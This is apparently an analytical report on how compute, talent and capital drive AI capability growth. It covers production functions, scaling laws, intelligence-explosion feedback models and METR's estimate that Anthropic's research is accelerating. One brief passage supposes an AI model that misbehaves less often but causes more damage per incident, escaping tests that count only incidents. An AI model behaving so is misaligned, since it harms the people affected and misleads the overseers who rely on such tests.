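OpenAI's staff survey gives a better, though still rough, estimate of the agents' value. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. For that researcher, six people with agents are worth at least as much as ten without, so the agents add about two-thirds of a person's work for each person who uses them. There are 3.1 agent-days for each human workday, so a day of agent time is worth about a fifth of a day of human work.

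This estimate combines running time from August with a survey published in November. Agent use rose in between, so each agent-day was probably worth less than estimated. The survey question was also hypothetical, and nobody had to give up any colleagues. Still, the answer suggests that agents already make a real difference, though a much smaller one than their running time implies.

### Talent or compute?

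AI agents do some of the same work as human researchers. They debug code that a person would otherwise have to debug, and researchers say they would trade colleagues for them. On this view, a talent series that excludes agents would stay almost flat while the amount of research work grows quickly.

The supply of AI labour behaves much more like that of compute. A company trains a model once and can run as many copies as its chips allow. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computing power used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They also warn that a copy may do far less work than a person. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. More efficient software would reduce the computing power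 needed to match an expert, so the supply could grow without waiting for a new generation of students.

Companies can also move chips between uses quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra for security reasons, and within a week Astra-class models were using 59 percent less computing capacity for reinforcement learning. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. A company can switch chips from experiments to running agents in the same way, but chips running agents are not available for experiments.

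The best solution is to count the chips once, as compute, and to treat AI research labour as something that compute produces. A model that adds agents to talent and leaves their chips in compute counts the same resource twice. Total research labour can then be written as

H + q·A

where H is the number of human researchers, A is the number of agents working full time, and q is the value of an agent relative to a person. Human talent stays a separate quantity with its own slow growth rate.

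The survey suggests that q·A is now about two-thirds of H at OpenAI. If H grew 13 percent a year and A quadrupled each year, in line with OpenAI's compute growth from 2023 to 2025, total research labour would grow 2.3-fold in the first year and 3.1-fold in the second, even with no improvement in the agents themselves. But adding the two terms assumes that agents can replace people in every part of the work. Where they can't, as in deciding what to study, scarce human talent may limit the rest of the work.

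Agent use has recently grown much faster than fourfold a year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, doubling about every month. OpenAI notes that shifts to more expensive models may explain part of the increase. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $2,400 pays for 50 of them around the clock. A thousand researchers at that level would need 50,000 chips, about 3 percent of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. The true share could be higher, because the heaviest users spend about ten times as much as the median, or lower, because customer prices include a profit margin. Five more monthly doublings would raise the share above 90 percent, leaving almost nothing for customers or experiments. Monthly doubling therefore has to end soon. After that, the agents' running time can grow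 only about as fast as OpenAI adds chips and runs its models more efficiently on them.

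## How talent, compute and capital combine into capability

Talent, compute and capital have grown at very different rates. Even if all three grew exponentially, capability would grow exponentially only if they combined in particular ways. Economists describe the combination with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any given amounts of the inputs.

An example shows how much the formula matters. Suppose compute quadruples every year, capital doubles and talent grows by 20 percent, with each starting at 1. These rates are illustrative, although OpenAI's compute did grow about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025.

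### When inputs multiply, their growth rates add

The most common production function, named Cobb-Douglas after the two men who introduced it, multiplies the inputs:

C = A·X^0.4·K^0.3·L^0.3

X is compute, K is capital, L is talent, and A is a constant that stands for everything else. The exponents are elasticities, so 1 percent more compute, with the other inputs unchanged, gives 0.4 percent more capability.

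Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rate of capability is the weighted sum of the inputs' growth rates:

β = 0.4·ln 4 + 0.3·ln 2 + 0.3·ln 1.2 = 0.554 + 0.208 + 0.055 = 0.817

Capability therefore grows by a factor of e^0.817, or about 2.3, each year and doubles every ten months. The growth is exactly exponential because the weights never change. Compute accounts for 68 percent of the growth and talent for only 7 percent.

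If managers buy the cheapest combination of inputs, each input's weight, which is its exponent, equals its share of spending. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used this result to set the weight of computing at 0.20, because pay made up 80 percent of the value added by American research organizations and left 20 percent for computing. Computing resources doubled about every two years. With a weight of 0.20, they contribute a fifth of that growth rate, or a doubling every ten years, which matches the growth of AI papers and patents.

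The match is less impressive than it looks because the calculation leaves out growth in the number of researchers. US programming jobs grew about 6 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. If AI talent grew equally fast, the formula would predict a doubling every six years. Papers and patents lie mostly above the model's predictions in the early decades and below them in the last one, as they would if the model overestimated the growth rate.

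AI performance grew faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk's index, built from thousands of machine-learning benchmarks, doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years. They suspect that compute used for AI grew faster than computing as a whole. Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If AI compute doubled every six months, a weight of 0.20 on compute would by itself double performance every 2.5 years.

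Frontier laboratories spend a smaller share of their budgets on people than most research organizations do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, close to the weight of 0.3 in the example.

### Fixed proportions and the slowest input

Suppose instead that every unit of progress takes a fixed recipe of chips, money and researcher time. Extra chips are then useless without the people to go with them, and capability equals the smallest of the three inputs:

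C = min(X, K, L)

In the example, talent is the smallest input, so capability grows 20 percent a year and doubles every 3.8 years. After five years it has grown 2.5-fold, compared with 59-fold when the inputs are multiplied together.

The slowest-growing input may not limit capability at first. If capital and talent both start out ten times as plentiful as the recipe requires, capability follows compute and quadruples every year for 1.9 years. Then compute catches up with talent, and growth drops to 20 percent a year. Capability therefore follows a piecewise exponential, and data from before the break contain no sign of it.

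A laboratory can delay this bottleneck by hiring faster than the field grows. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, capital would be the slowest-growing input in the example, or tied for slowest, and capability would double each year.

Technology that gets more out of each person has the same effect as hiring. If 20 percent more researchers each got 50 percent more done, effective talent would be 1.8 times as large. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe whole economies the same way. As output grows, machines accumulate but the number of workers does not keep up, so labour becomes the scarce input. Developed countries have kept growing since the Industrial Revolution by making each worker about 2 percent more productive each year.

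### Inputs that partly replace each other

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these two. Economists cover the range with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

C = (0.4·X^ρ + 0.3·K^ρ + 0.3·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. The formula approaches fixed proportions as σ approaches 0, and Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches 1. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

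The growth rate of capability is still a weighted average of the inputs' growth rates, but the weights now change over time. They shift towards the slowest-growing input if the inputs are complements, and towards the fastest-growing if they are substitutes.

| σ | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 5 | Total growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.2× | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 1.3× | 7.7× |
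| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.3× | 2.3× | 59× |
| 2 | 2.4× | 3.5× | 224× |

When the three inputs grow exponentially but at different rates, capability's growth rate falls for years at σ = 0.5 and rises at σ = 2. In this family, capability is then exactly exponential only if σ is 1, or if σ is 0 and the same input stays scarcest throughout.

If the inputs are complements and talent stays fixed, unlimited compute and capital can raise capability by at most a factor of 0.3^(1/ρ). That limit is 3.3 at σ = 0.5, 17 at σ = 0.7 and about 51,000 at σ = 0.9. A limit of 3.3 would matter almost at once, but one of 51,000 might not matter for a decade or more. The timing of the bottleneck therefore depends on how strongly the inputs complement each other.

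Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI making this point about AI research, with compute as the scarce input. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, but for comparison cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

The ceiling rises as AI takes over more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a CES combination of human labour and effective compute, with σ at 0.61. If AI can do a share p of the research tasks, even unlimited compute can multiply the researchers' output by at most

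(1 − p)^(−1/(1 − σ))

This is 5.9 when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90 percent of them.

### What the data show about substitution

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure σ for AI research, and it produced two incompatible estimates. It uses 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years. If the laboratories responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two must be good substitutes. This approach gave one of the two estimates, a σ of 2.58.

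But researchers may need experiments on models close to the frontier, and those require more compute as the frontier moves. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version that uses the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean fixed proportions. In the example above, replacing the first estimate with the second reduces growth over five years from more than 200-fold to 2.5-fold.

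Neither estimate is very reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no annual figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. A different ratio would not affect the estimates if it stayed constant. If the ratio changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because the assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

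The answer may also depend on the level of analysis. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) shows that firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can add up to an economy with a CES production function, if they differ in the right way. A single experiment may need an exact number of chips and people even though the industry can trade one for the other. An estimate from four companies is therefore a poor guide to σ for the whole field.

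Forecasters often just assume a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it at 1 and acknowledges that this choice matters because, in its model, the stock of compute grows faster than the number of scientists. The same caveat applies to any forecast that multiplies a fast-growing input by a slow-growing one.

### Counting the same money twice

Like many real forecasts, the worked example wrongly treats capital, compute and talent as independent inputs, even though capital buys compute and hires talent. Capital's weight of 0.3 means that 1 percent more money raises capability by 0.3 percent even if compute and talent stay the same. That can happen only if the money buys something else that raises capability, such as data, so capital belongs in the formula only if it stands for those other purchases.

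If capital adds nothing to capability beyond the talent and compute it buys, its weight has to be reassigned to them. Giving all of that weight to compute raises capability growth from 2.3-fold to 2.8-fold a year, while giving it all to talent lowers growth to 1.9-fold.

The three growth rates may be incompatible. Suppose capital means the company's annual budget, the company rents its compute, and a dollar buys 49 percent more compute each year, as Epoch AI found for AI chips. Quadrupling compute every year then requires spending 2.7 times as much on it each year, while the budget only doubles. If compute starts at 40 percent of the budget, it takes up the whole budget after about three years.

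Cunningham and colleagues avoid double counting by splitting the growth of research spending into a price part and a quantity part:

growth of spending = growth of input prices + growth of input quantities

Each part is an average over the inputs, weighted by their share of spending. The quantity part is the growth of research effort.

Suppose a laboratory's research budget doubles every year, with 60 percent going to compute and 40 percent to staff. Each year, a dollar buys 49 percent more compute and pay rises by 20 percent. The laboratory can therefore buy three times as much compute and hire 1.7 times as many people each year, and the weighted average of the two growth rates gives a 2.4-fold increase in research effort. Subtracting the weighted average growth in prices from the growth in the budget gives the same result. An analyst can calculate research effort from either the quantities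 or the price-adjusted budget, but adding the budget as a third input would count every dollar twice.

Composite indices can also go wrong by adding inputs measured in different units. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) reviews AI sovereignty, which broadly means who controls the AI that a country depends on. It proposes an equation for how institutions gain and lose capability, but Tran warns that the equation does not justify "adding currency, researcher counts, computing hours and elapsed time".

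When researchers and money are added together, the ranking of two laboratories can depend on the unit of money. Suppose one laboratory has 100 researchers and $50 million, and another has 50 researchers and $80 million. With money in millions of dollars, the sums are 150 and 130, so the first laboratory ranks higher. With money in thousands of dollars, the sums are 50,100 and 80,050, so the second ranks higher. Multiplying researchers by money ranks the first laboratory higher in either unit, because changing the unit scales both products equally.

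Tran adds that resources alone are not enough to determine capability, because institutions differ in how much of their inputs they convert and how much they later lose. Suppose two countries each take in 100 units of new knowledge a year. One converts 50 percent of it into capability and loses 10 units of existing capability, while the other converts 80 percent and loses 40 units. Both gain 40 units, so even a perfect record of inputs and net gains would not show which country better retains what it learns.

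### Scaling laws

Compute is the one input whose effect on AI models researchers have measured in controlled experiments. The result is a set of scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the compute used to train it:

loss = E + B·X^(−a)

Loss here is pretraining loss, X is training compute, and B and a are constants. More compute reduces the loss only toward E, a floor that exists because nobody could predict every next word of a text.

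The gap between a model's loss and its floor shrinks slowly. To halve it, a developer has to multiply compute by 2^(1/a), where *a* is the scaling exponent. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, put this factor at roughly 90 for the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used version from 2022, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.15. If compute quadruples every year, each halving takes 3.2 years. In a hypothetical case where loss starts at 2.0 and the floor is 1.5, loss would fall to 1.75 after 3.2 years and to 1.625 after 6.5. When compute grows exponentially, loss therefore decays exponentially towards its floor, which looks like stagnation on a chart of total loss.

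### Bounded and unbounded measures

Whether capability grows exponentially with compute depends on how this shrinking error is converted into a score. Suppose an AI fails a task if it gets any step wrong. With an error rate of ε per step, it completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. The longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error doubles that length.

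The table applies this to a model that starts with a 1 percent error rate per step, while compute quadruples every year. "Nines of reliability" is the base-10 logarithm of 1/ε, so a model that gets 99 percent of steps right has two nines.

| Years | Compute | Error per step | Success on a 100-step task | Nines of reliability | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1% | 37% | 2.0 | 69 steps |
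| 3.2 | 90× | 0.5% | 61% | 2.3 | 138 steps |
| 6.5 | 8,100× | 0.25% | 78% | 2.6 | 277 steps |
| 9.7 | 729,000× | 0.125% | 88% | 2.9 | 554 steps |

For the same model and the same falling error rate, the success rate flattens out as it nears 100 percent, the number of nines in that rate rises in a straight line, and the length of task grows exponentially.

By the same calculation, if compute grows exponentially over time, a measure that rises as a power of compute also grows exponentially, and one that rises with the logarithm of compute grows linearly. A measure that follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, as benchmark scores roughly do, also follows a logistic curve in time.

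Fogelson and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why METR's time horizon grows exponentially, but it explains the shape of the growth better than the speed. At fourfold annual growth in compute, the horizon in the table takes 3.2 years to double, while METR measured a doubling about every seven months. Even 30-fold annual growth in effective compute, the top of the estimated range, gives a doubling time of 16 months. Either errors on METR's tasks fall much faster with compute than the text-prediction law implies, or something outside the simple model helps, such as an AI's ability to notice and correct its own mistakes.

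In games too, one measure of capability keeps rising while another levels off. If strength is defined so that a player's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength, the strength of game-playing programs has risen as a power of compute. In a game without draws, strength has no upper limit, but a win rate can't exceed 100 percent. Chess programs have kept improving, but one running on any cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so further gains make no difference against human opponents.

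Fogelson and colleagues mainly study whether developers with small budgets can catch up. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between a developer whose compute grows quickly and one whose compute grows more slowly eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it doesn't. They prove that every bounded measure is meek. A sufficiently regular unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows very slowly.

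The illustration by Fogelson and colleagues starts in March 2023 with two developers level with GPT-4. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but only one also triples its spending every year. The other therefore moves along METR's trend at about 55 percent of the speed. With the illustration's parameters, after five years the bigger spender has a time horizon of 37 hours and an 87 percent success rate on a four-hour task, while the other has a horizon of 2.6 hours and a 41 percent success rate. After ten years the horizons are about 14,000 and 67 hours, but the gap in success rates on the four-hour task has shrunk to 8 percentage points. Fogelson and colleagues present these figures as stylized estimates, and a horizon of 14,000 hours is far beyond anything METR's tasks could test. The illustration also assumes that the laboratories don't keep their best methods to themselves.

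The right measure depends on what the user wants from the system. A software engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours mainly cares about its success rate over that time. More compute eventually stops helping her, but it keeps helping an engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible job.

Harm can be unbounded in the same way. Fogelson and colleagues consider a model that misbehaves less often over time but does more damage each time because it is more capable. If the frequency fell by 19 percent a year, as in the table, expected harm would still rise whenever the damage per incident grew by more than 24 percent a year. A test that only counted incidents would show improvement even as expected harm rose.

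### Discoveries get more expensive

Some people would measure capability by what AI discovers. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models an AI system that generates candidate discoveries, checks them, keeps the ones that pass and retrains on them. Its main result is that D discoveries require compute proportional to D^α, where the exponent α is greater than 1.

Each new discovery takes more resources than the last because the system keeps finding the same things again. If we rank all possible discoveries from easiest to hardest, and the chance of hitting discovery j is proportional to j^(−α), then after S valid results discovery j has turned up about S·j^(−α) times on average. This average is above one for ranks below roughly S^(1/α) and below one for higher ranks, so the number of different discoveries grows as S^(1/α).

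If compute grows at a constant rate β, discoveries can then grow exponentially too, but only at the rate

β/α

The doubling time becomes α times as long. If compute quadruples every year, discoveries grow 2.5-fold a year when α is 1.5, and twofold when α is 2. When α is 2, the thousandth discovery takes about ten times as much compute as the hundredth. As long as α stays constant, the rising compute needed per discovery lowers the growth rate, but growth remains exponential.

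This requires that a steady share of the system's output be valid and that the checker accept a steady share of the valid output. Retraining must not narrow the search to variations on early successes, and the supply of possible discoveries must be far from exhausted. In a finite field, growth eventually levels off however much compute is available. Avestimehr and colleagues stress that the law is not universal, and they do not estimate α for any real field.

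Checking is probably the weakest point. Suppose half of what the system generates is wrong and the checker accepts 1 percent of the errors. If 1 percent of the output is new and valid, about a third of the newly accepted results are false. If new valid results fall to 0.1 percent of the output, 83 percent of the newly accepted results are false. The checker therefore has to improve as discoveries become rarer, to keep the share of false results from rising.

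The formula also leaves out the work of checking candidates. A proof assistant can check a formal proof mechanically, but a new molecule may need laboratory tests. If a human expert must check every candidate, candidates and experts combine in fixed proportions, and the slower-growing input limits growth. With talent growing 20 percent a year and α at 2, discoveries would then grow by less than 10 percent a year, however fast compute grew.

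Even if the number of discoveries grows exponentially at a steady rate, capability grows exponentially only if each discovery adds the same amount. If each discovery instead improved the existing system by 1 percent, capability would grow doubly exponentially. If later discoveries added less than earlier ones, capability would grow more slowly than the number of discoveries.

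## When better AI speeds up AI research

A production function takes the amounts of talent, compute and capital as given. Once AI does part of the research, capability becomes an input to its own growth, because a better AI can help build its successor sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme version of this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Whether growth stays exponential depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up the next one.

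### The feedback equation

The simplest model of the loop is the equation from which Ord derives several growth curves:

dC/dt = k·C^r

Here k sets the overall speed, and r is the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by 1 percent. Growth is exponential if r is 1. For any other r, dividing both sides by C^r and integrating gives

C(t) = C0·[1 + (1 − r)·β0·t]^(1/(1 − r))

where β0 = k·C0^(r−1) is the growth rate at the start. If r is below 1, the bracket grows steadily and the growth rate of C keeps falling. If r is above 1, the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at

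t* = 1/((r − 1)·β0)

at which point C is infinite. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and is initially doubling every six months.

| r | C after five years | Doubling time by then | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 27 months | never |
| 0.9 | 194 | 10 months | never |
| 1 | 1,024 | 6 months | never |
| 1.1 | 135,000 | 1.8 months | after 7.2 years |
| 1.5 | – | – | after 1.4 years |

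Raising r from 0.9 to 1.1 multiplies the five-year forecast by about 700. No data on AI progress are precise enough to distinguish those two values reliably.

People have predicted dates for infinite growth before. In 1960, three researchers fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data and wrongly predicted from this curve that the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026).

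Ord explains how a fairly conservative economic model can produce an r above 1. Let C be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so research labour is proportional to C. The speed of progress rises with labour to the power λ, which is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate of C by C^(−d). Together these give

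r = 1 + λ − d

so growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than d. The ratio λ/d is Eth and Davidson's measure of the returns to software research, which they also call r. Li and colleagues use illustrative values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for d, which make the exponent 1.39. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, C would become infinite after 16.7 months. Ord points out that this is a model of an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that an explosion in intelligence remains to be modelled.

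### The knife-edge argument and Ord's reply

Growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1, and a number drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 1. Economists therefore call exponential growth a knife-edge case. If feedback alone drives AI progress, we should expect the growth rate to rise or fall over time, unless there is a specific reason for r to be 1.

The argument is weaker over short periods. With r at 0.99 or 1.01, the quantity in the table would reach about 810 or 1,320 after five years, and most forecasters would accept an exponential model with errors of that size.

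It also doesn't apply when growth comes partly from outside the loop. If r is below 1 but k grows at a constant rate n because a company keeps adding chips and staff, capability eventually grows exponentially at the rate n/(1 − r), whatever the exact value of r. For example, if k doubles every year and r is 0.5, capability eventually quadruples every year. This is a more natural explanation for the steady trends of the past decade than an r of exactly 1, since inputs were growing fast and AI did little of the research.

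Ord himself objects that the knife-edge argument assumes a power law. The argument is about how likely r is to be 1 in functions of the form k·C^r, but nobody knows that the true function has this form. The speed of progress could instead be k·C·log C, which produces doubly exponential growth that accelerates but never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord suggests this could happen if C is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log C because they learn a little from each other. He concedes that the range of such functions is narrow, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push progress out of it.

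The example does show that measuring r cannot settle whether growth will reach infinity. For C·ln C, the percentage by which progress speeds up per 1 percent of capability is

1 + 1/ln C

At C = 1,000, the slope of the logarithm of the improvement rate against the logarithm of capability is 1.14. A forecaster who measured the slope there and assumed a power law would predict infinite capability on a definite date, although the true curve stays finite at every date. Jafari and colleagues propose this kind of test, in which a company tracks the slope as capability grows. The test can detect acceleration over the measured range, but whether capability becomes infinite depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has observed.

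The result also depends on the scale used to measure capability. If capability in minutes grows exponentially, r is 1, but the logarithm of those minutes grows linearly, so its r is 0. Jafari and colleagues write that rescaling the underlying scores leaves the exponent unchanged, which is wrong when the rescaling is logarithmic. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does too, but a bounded measure of the same progress cannot. Ord's example is the average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system stops making mistakes. On a chart of success rates, the line simply reaches 100 percent. He notes that METR's time horizon works in a similar way, so even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on one kind of task.

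### How long each turn of the loop takes

In a differential equation, every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help build another. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*. It ranges from seconds for rewriting the software around a model, to months for improving pretraining, to decades for developing a new way of printing chips.

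If the generation time has a minimum, capability can't become infinite by any fixed date, because only a finite number of turns fit into the time available and each adds a finite amount. A loop in which each turn adds C² would give a hyperbola in continuous time, but with a minimum generation time it produces doubly exponential growth. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on fall too slowly, because their sum has no limit.

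The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of this kind in 1985. Suppose AI does the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need time to make the chips, speed doubles only five times in those four years, reaching 32 times its starting level. From then on, growth is exponential again, at 16-fold a year.

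Ord considers this kind of trajectory plausible for AI. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. When generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then eventually levels off as capability approaches some limit. On this view, the exponential model could describe the years before automation and a period after it, but with a different β for each, so a forecast that kept the old β after the transition would be badly wrong.

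Li and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed delay. In their model, AI contributes to research only from D months after its invention, so the speed of progress at time t depends on the AI labour available at time t − D. In any D-month period, all the labour comes from AI that existed before the period began. That labour is finite, so progress during the period is finite too, and the same reasoning applies to each later period. Any fixed delay, however short, therefore prevents a blow-up in this model, whatever the returns to research.

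The delay keeps capability from becoming infinite, but growth is still extremely fast. With a delay of three months and λ/d at 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, a system at 10 times its original level would be at 100 times after 6.4 months, 10,000 times after 13 and 100 million times after 19. Growth is faster than on Ord's trajectory because each turn of the loop multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, whereas Ord assumes the factor stays the same. The proof covers only systems in which all feedback is delayed, so it would not apply to an agent that could improve its own tools at once, without waiting for a new model.

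### Two conditions for an explosion

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli asks when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. He doesn't treat AI labour as a single quantity, which would assume that enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Instead, he separates two kinds of improvement. AI can get better at tasks it already does, so that each chip produces more research, and it can learn to do tasks that only people could do before.

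Progress accelerates if and only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the efficiency of AI on the tasks it already does and the most research that the laboratory could produce with unlimited AI labour. The tasks that still need people set that maximum.

If efficiency is the only thing that improves fast enough, AI finishes its share of the work ever more quickly, and the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck.

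If the range of tasks AI can do grows fast enough but the supply of AI labour does not, a laboratory runs short of AI labour. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. Its total research labour is equivalent to 2,000 researchers however many tasks AI can do, and it makes full use of that labour once AI can do half of them. Automating more tasks after that only spreads the same chips across more tasks. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed amount of labour produces slower and slower growth.

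Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends. Each year, efficiency on a fixed task has improved about 2.5-fold and staff at leading laboratories has grown 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these factors gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. For the range of tasks, he combines METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. If AI researchers' work resembles METR's tasks, this gives returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

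Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for the range of tasks. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of draws, and only the efficiency condition failed in another 37 percent. He warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it partly reflects how he chose the ranges.

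Better data on efficiency would help most. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Using Ho and colleagues' sixfold annual gain would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 2.1. But that gain is in the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, while the number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run the model, which could improve at quite a different rate.

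Even if both conditions hold, a shortage of compute for experiments could stop the acceleration, and the model leaves this out. It also holds physical compute fixed, so progress won't necessarily slow if the conditions fail but companies keep adding chips.

### Exponential compute and a much faster finish

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts growing compute and feedback from AI into a single equation:

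dF/dt = φ(F)·(x·K)^ε

F is the same capability index, from 0 to 1, as in Gan's model of competing labs. K is installed compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the half of it that goes into research. The exponent ε is 0.5, so extra compute has diminishing returns. The function φ(F) describes the feedback. Gan assumes it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1, so the best AI makes research ten times as fast with the same compute.

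With his numbers and t in months, this becomes

dF/dt = 0.0123·10^F·2^(t/12)

and the solution is

1 − 10^(−F) = 0.492·(2^(t/12) − 1)

F reaches 0.5 at t = 15.1 months and 1 at 18 months, so the second half of the scale takes only about 3 months, although compute grows at the same percentage rate throughout. Switching off each source of acceleration in turn shows how much it contributes.

| Compute grows | AI speeds up research | Months to halfway | Months to the end |
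|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 40 | 81 |
| yes | no | 21 | 30 |
| no | yes | 24 | 32 |
| yes | yes | 15 | 18 |

Growing compute and feedback each save about the same amount of time alone, and the fast finish comes from having both. By month 18, research runs 28 times as fast as at the start, because better AI speeds it up 10 times and more compute speeds it up another 2.8 times.

The same formula would reach infinity after 19.2 months, five weeks after the end of the scale. Gan's index stops at 1, so this never happens in his model, but being so close to that point makes the last few months very sensitive to how φ behaves near the top. Gan takes the 18-month total from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project and assumes the tenfold speed-up, rather than estimating either from data.

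The equation shows why a pause in research delays progress by less than the length of the pause. Suppose a laboratory stops capability research for the first 12 months but keeps adding chips. When it resumes, research runs twice as fast as it would have at the start, and the laboratory reaches the end of the scale at month 23, only about 5 months later than it would have without the pause. Gan applies this to agreements between countries. In his example, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had just stopped, but only 5.7 months if the pause had already lasted two years. Inspectors would have about half as long to discover that the rival was cheating.

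### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether feedback is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

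METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

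Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The direction of the change is therefore better established than its size.

The index rises in roughly a straight line when time horizons grow exponentially, so a line 1.9 times as steep means a β 1.9 times as large. METR's time horizons had been doubling about every 131 days since 2023. If the relation between the index and time horizons has not changed, Anthropic's would now double about every 69 days.

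METR tentatively judges that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On that estimate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, and everything else for about 0.2. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

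Anthropic's own public statement was more cautious. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

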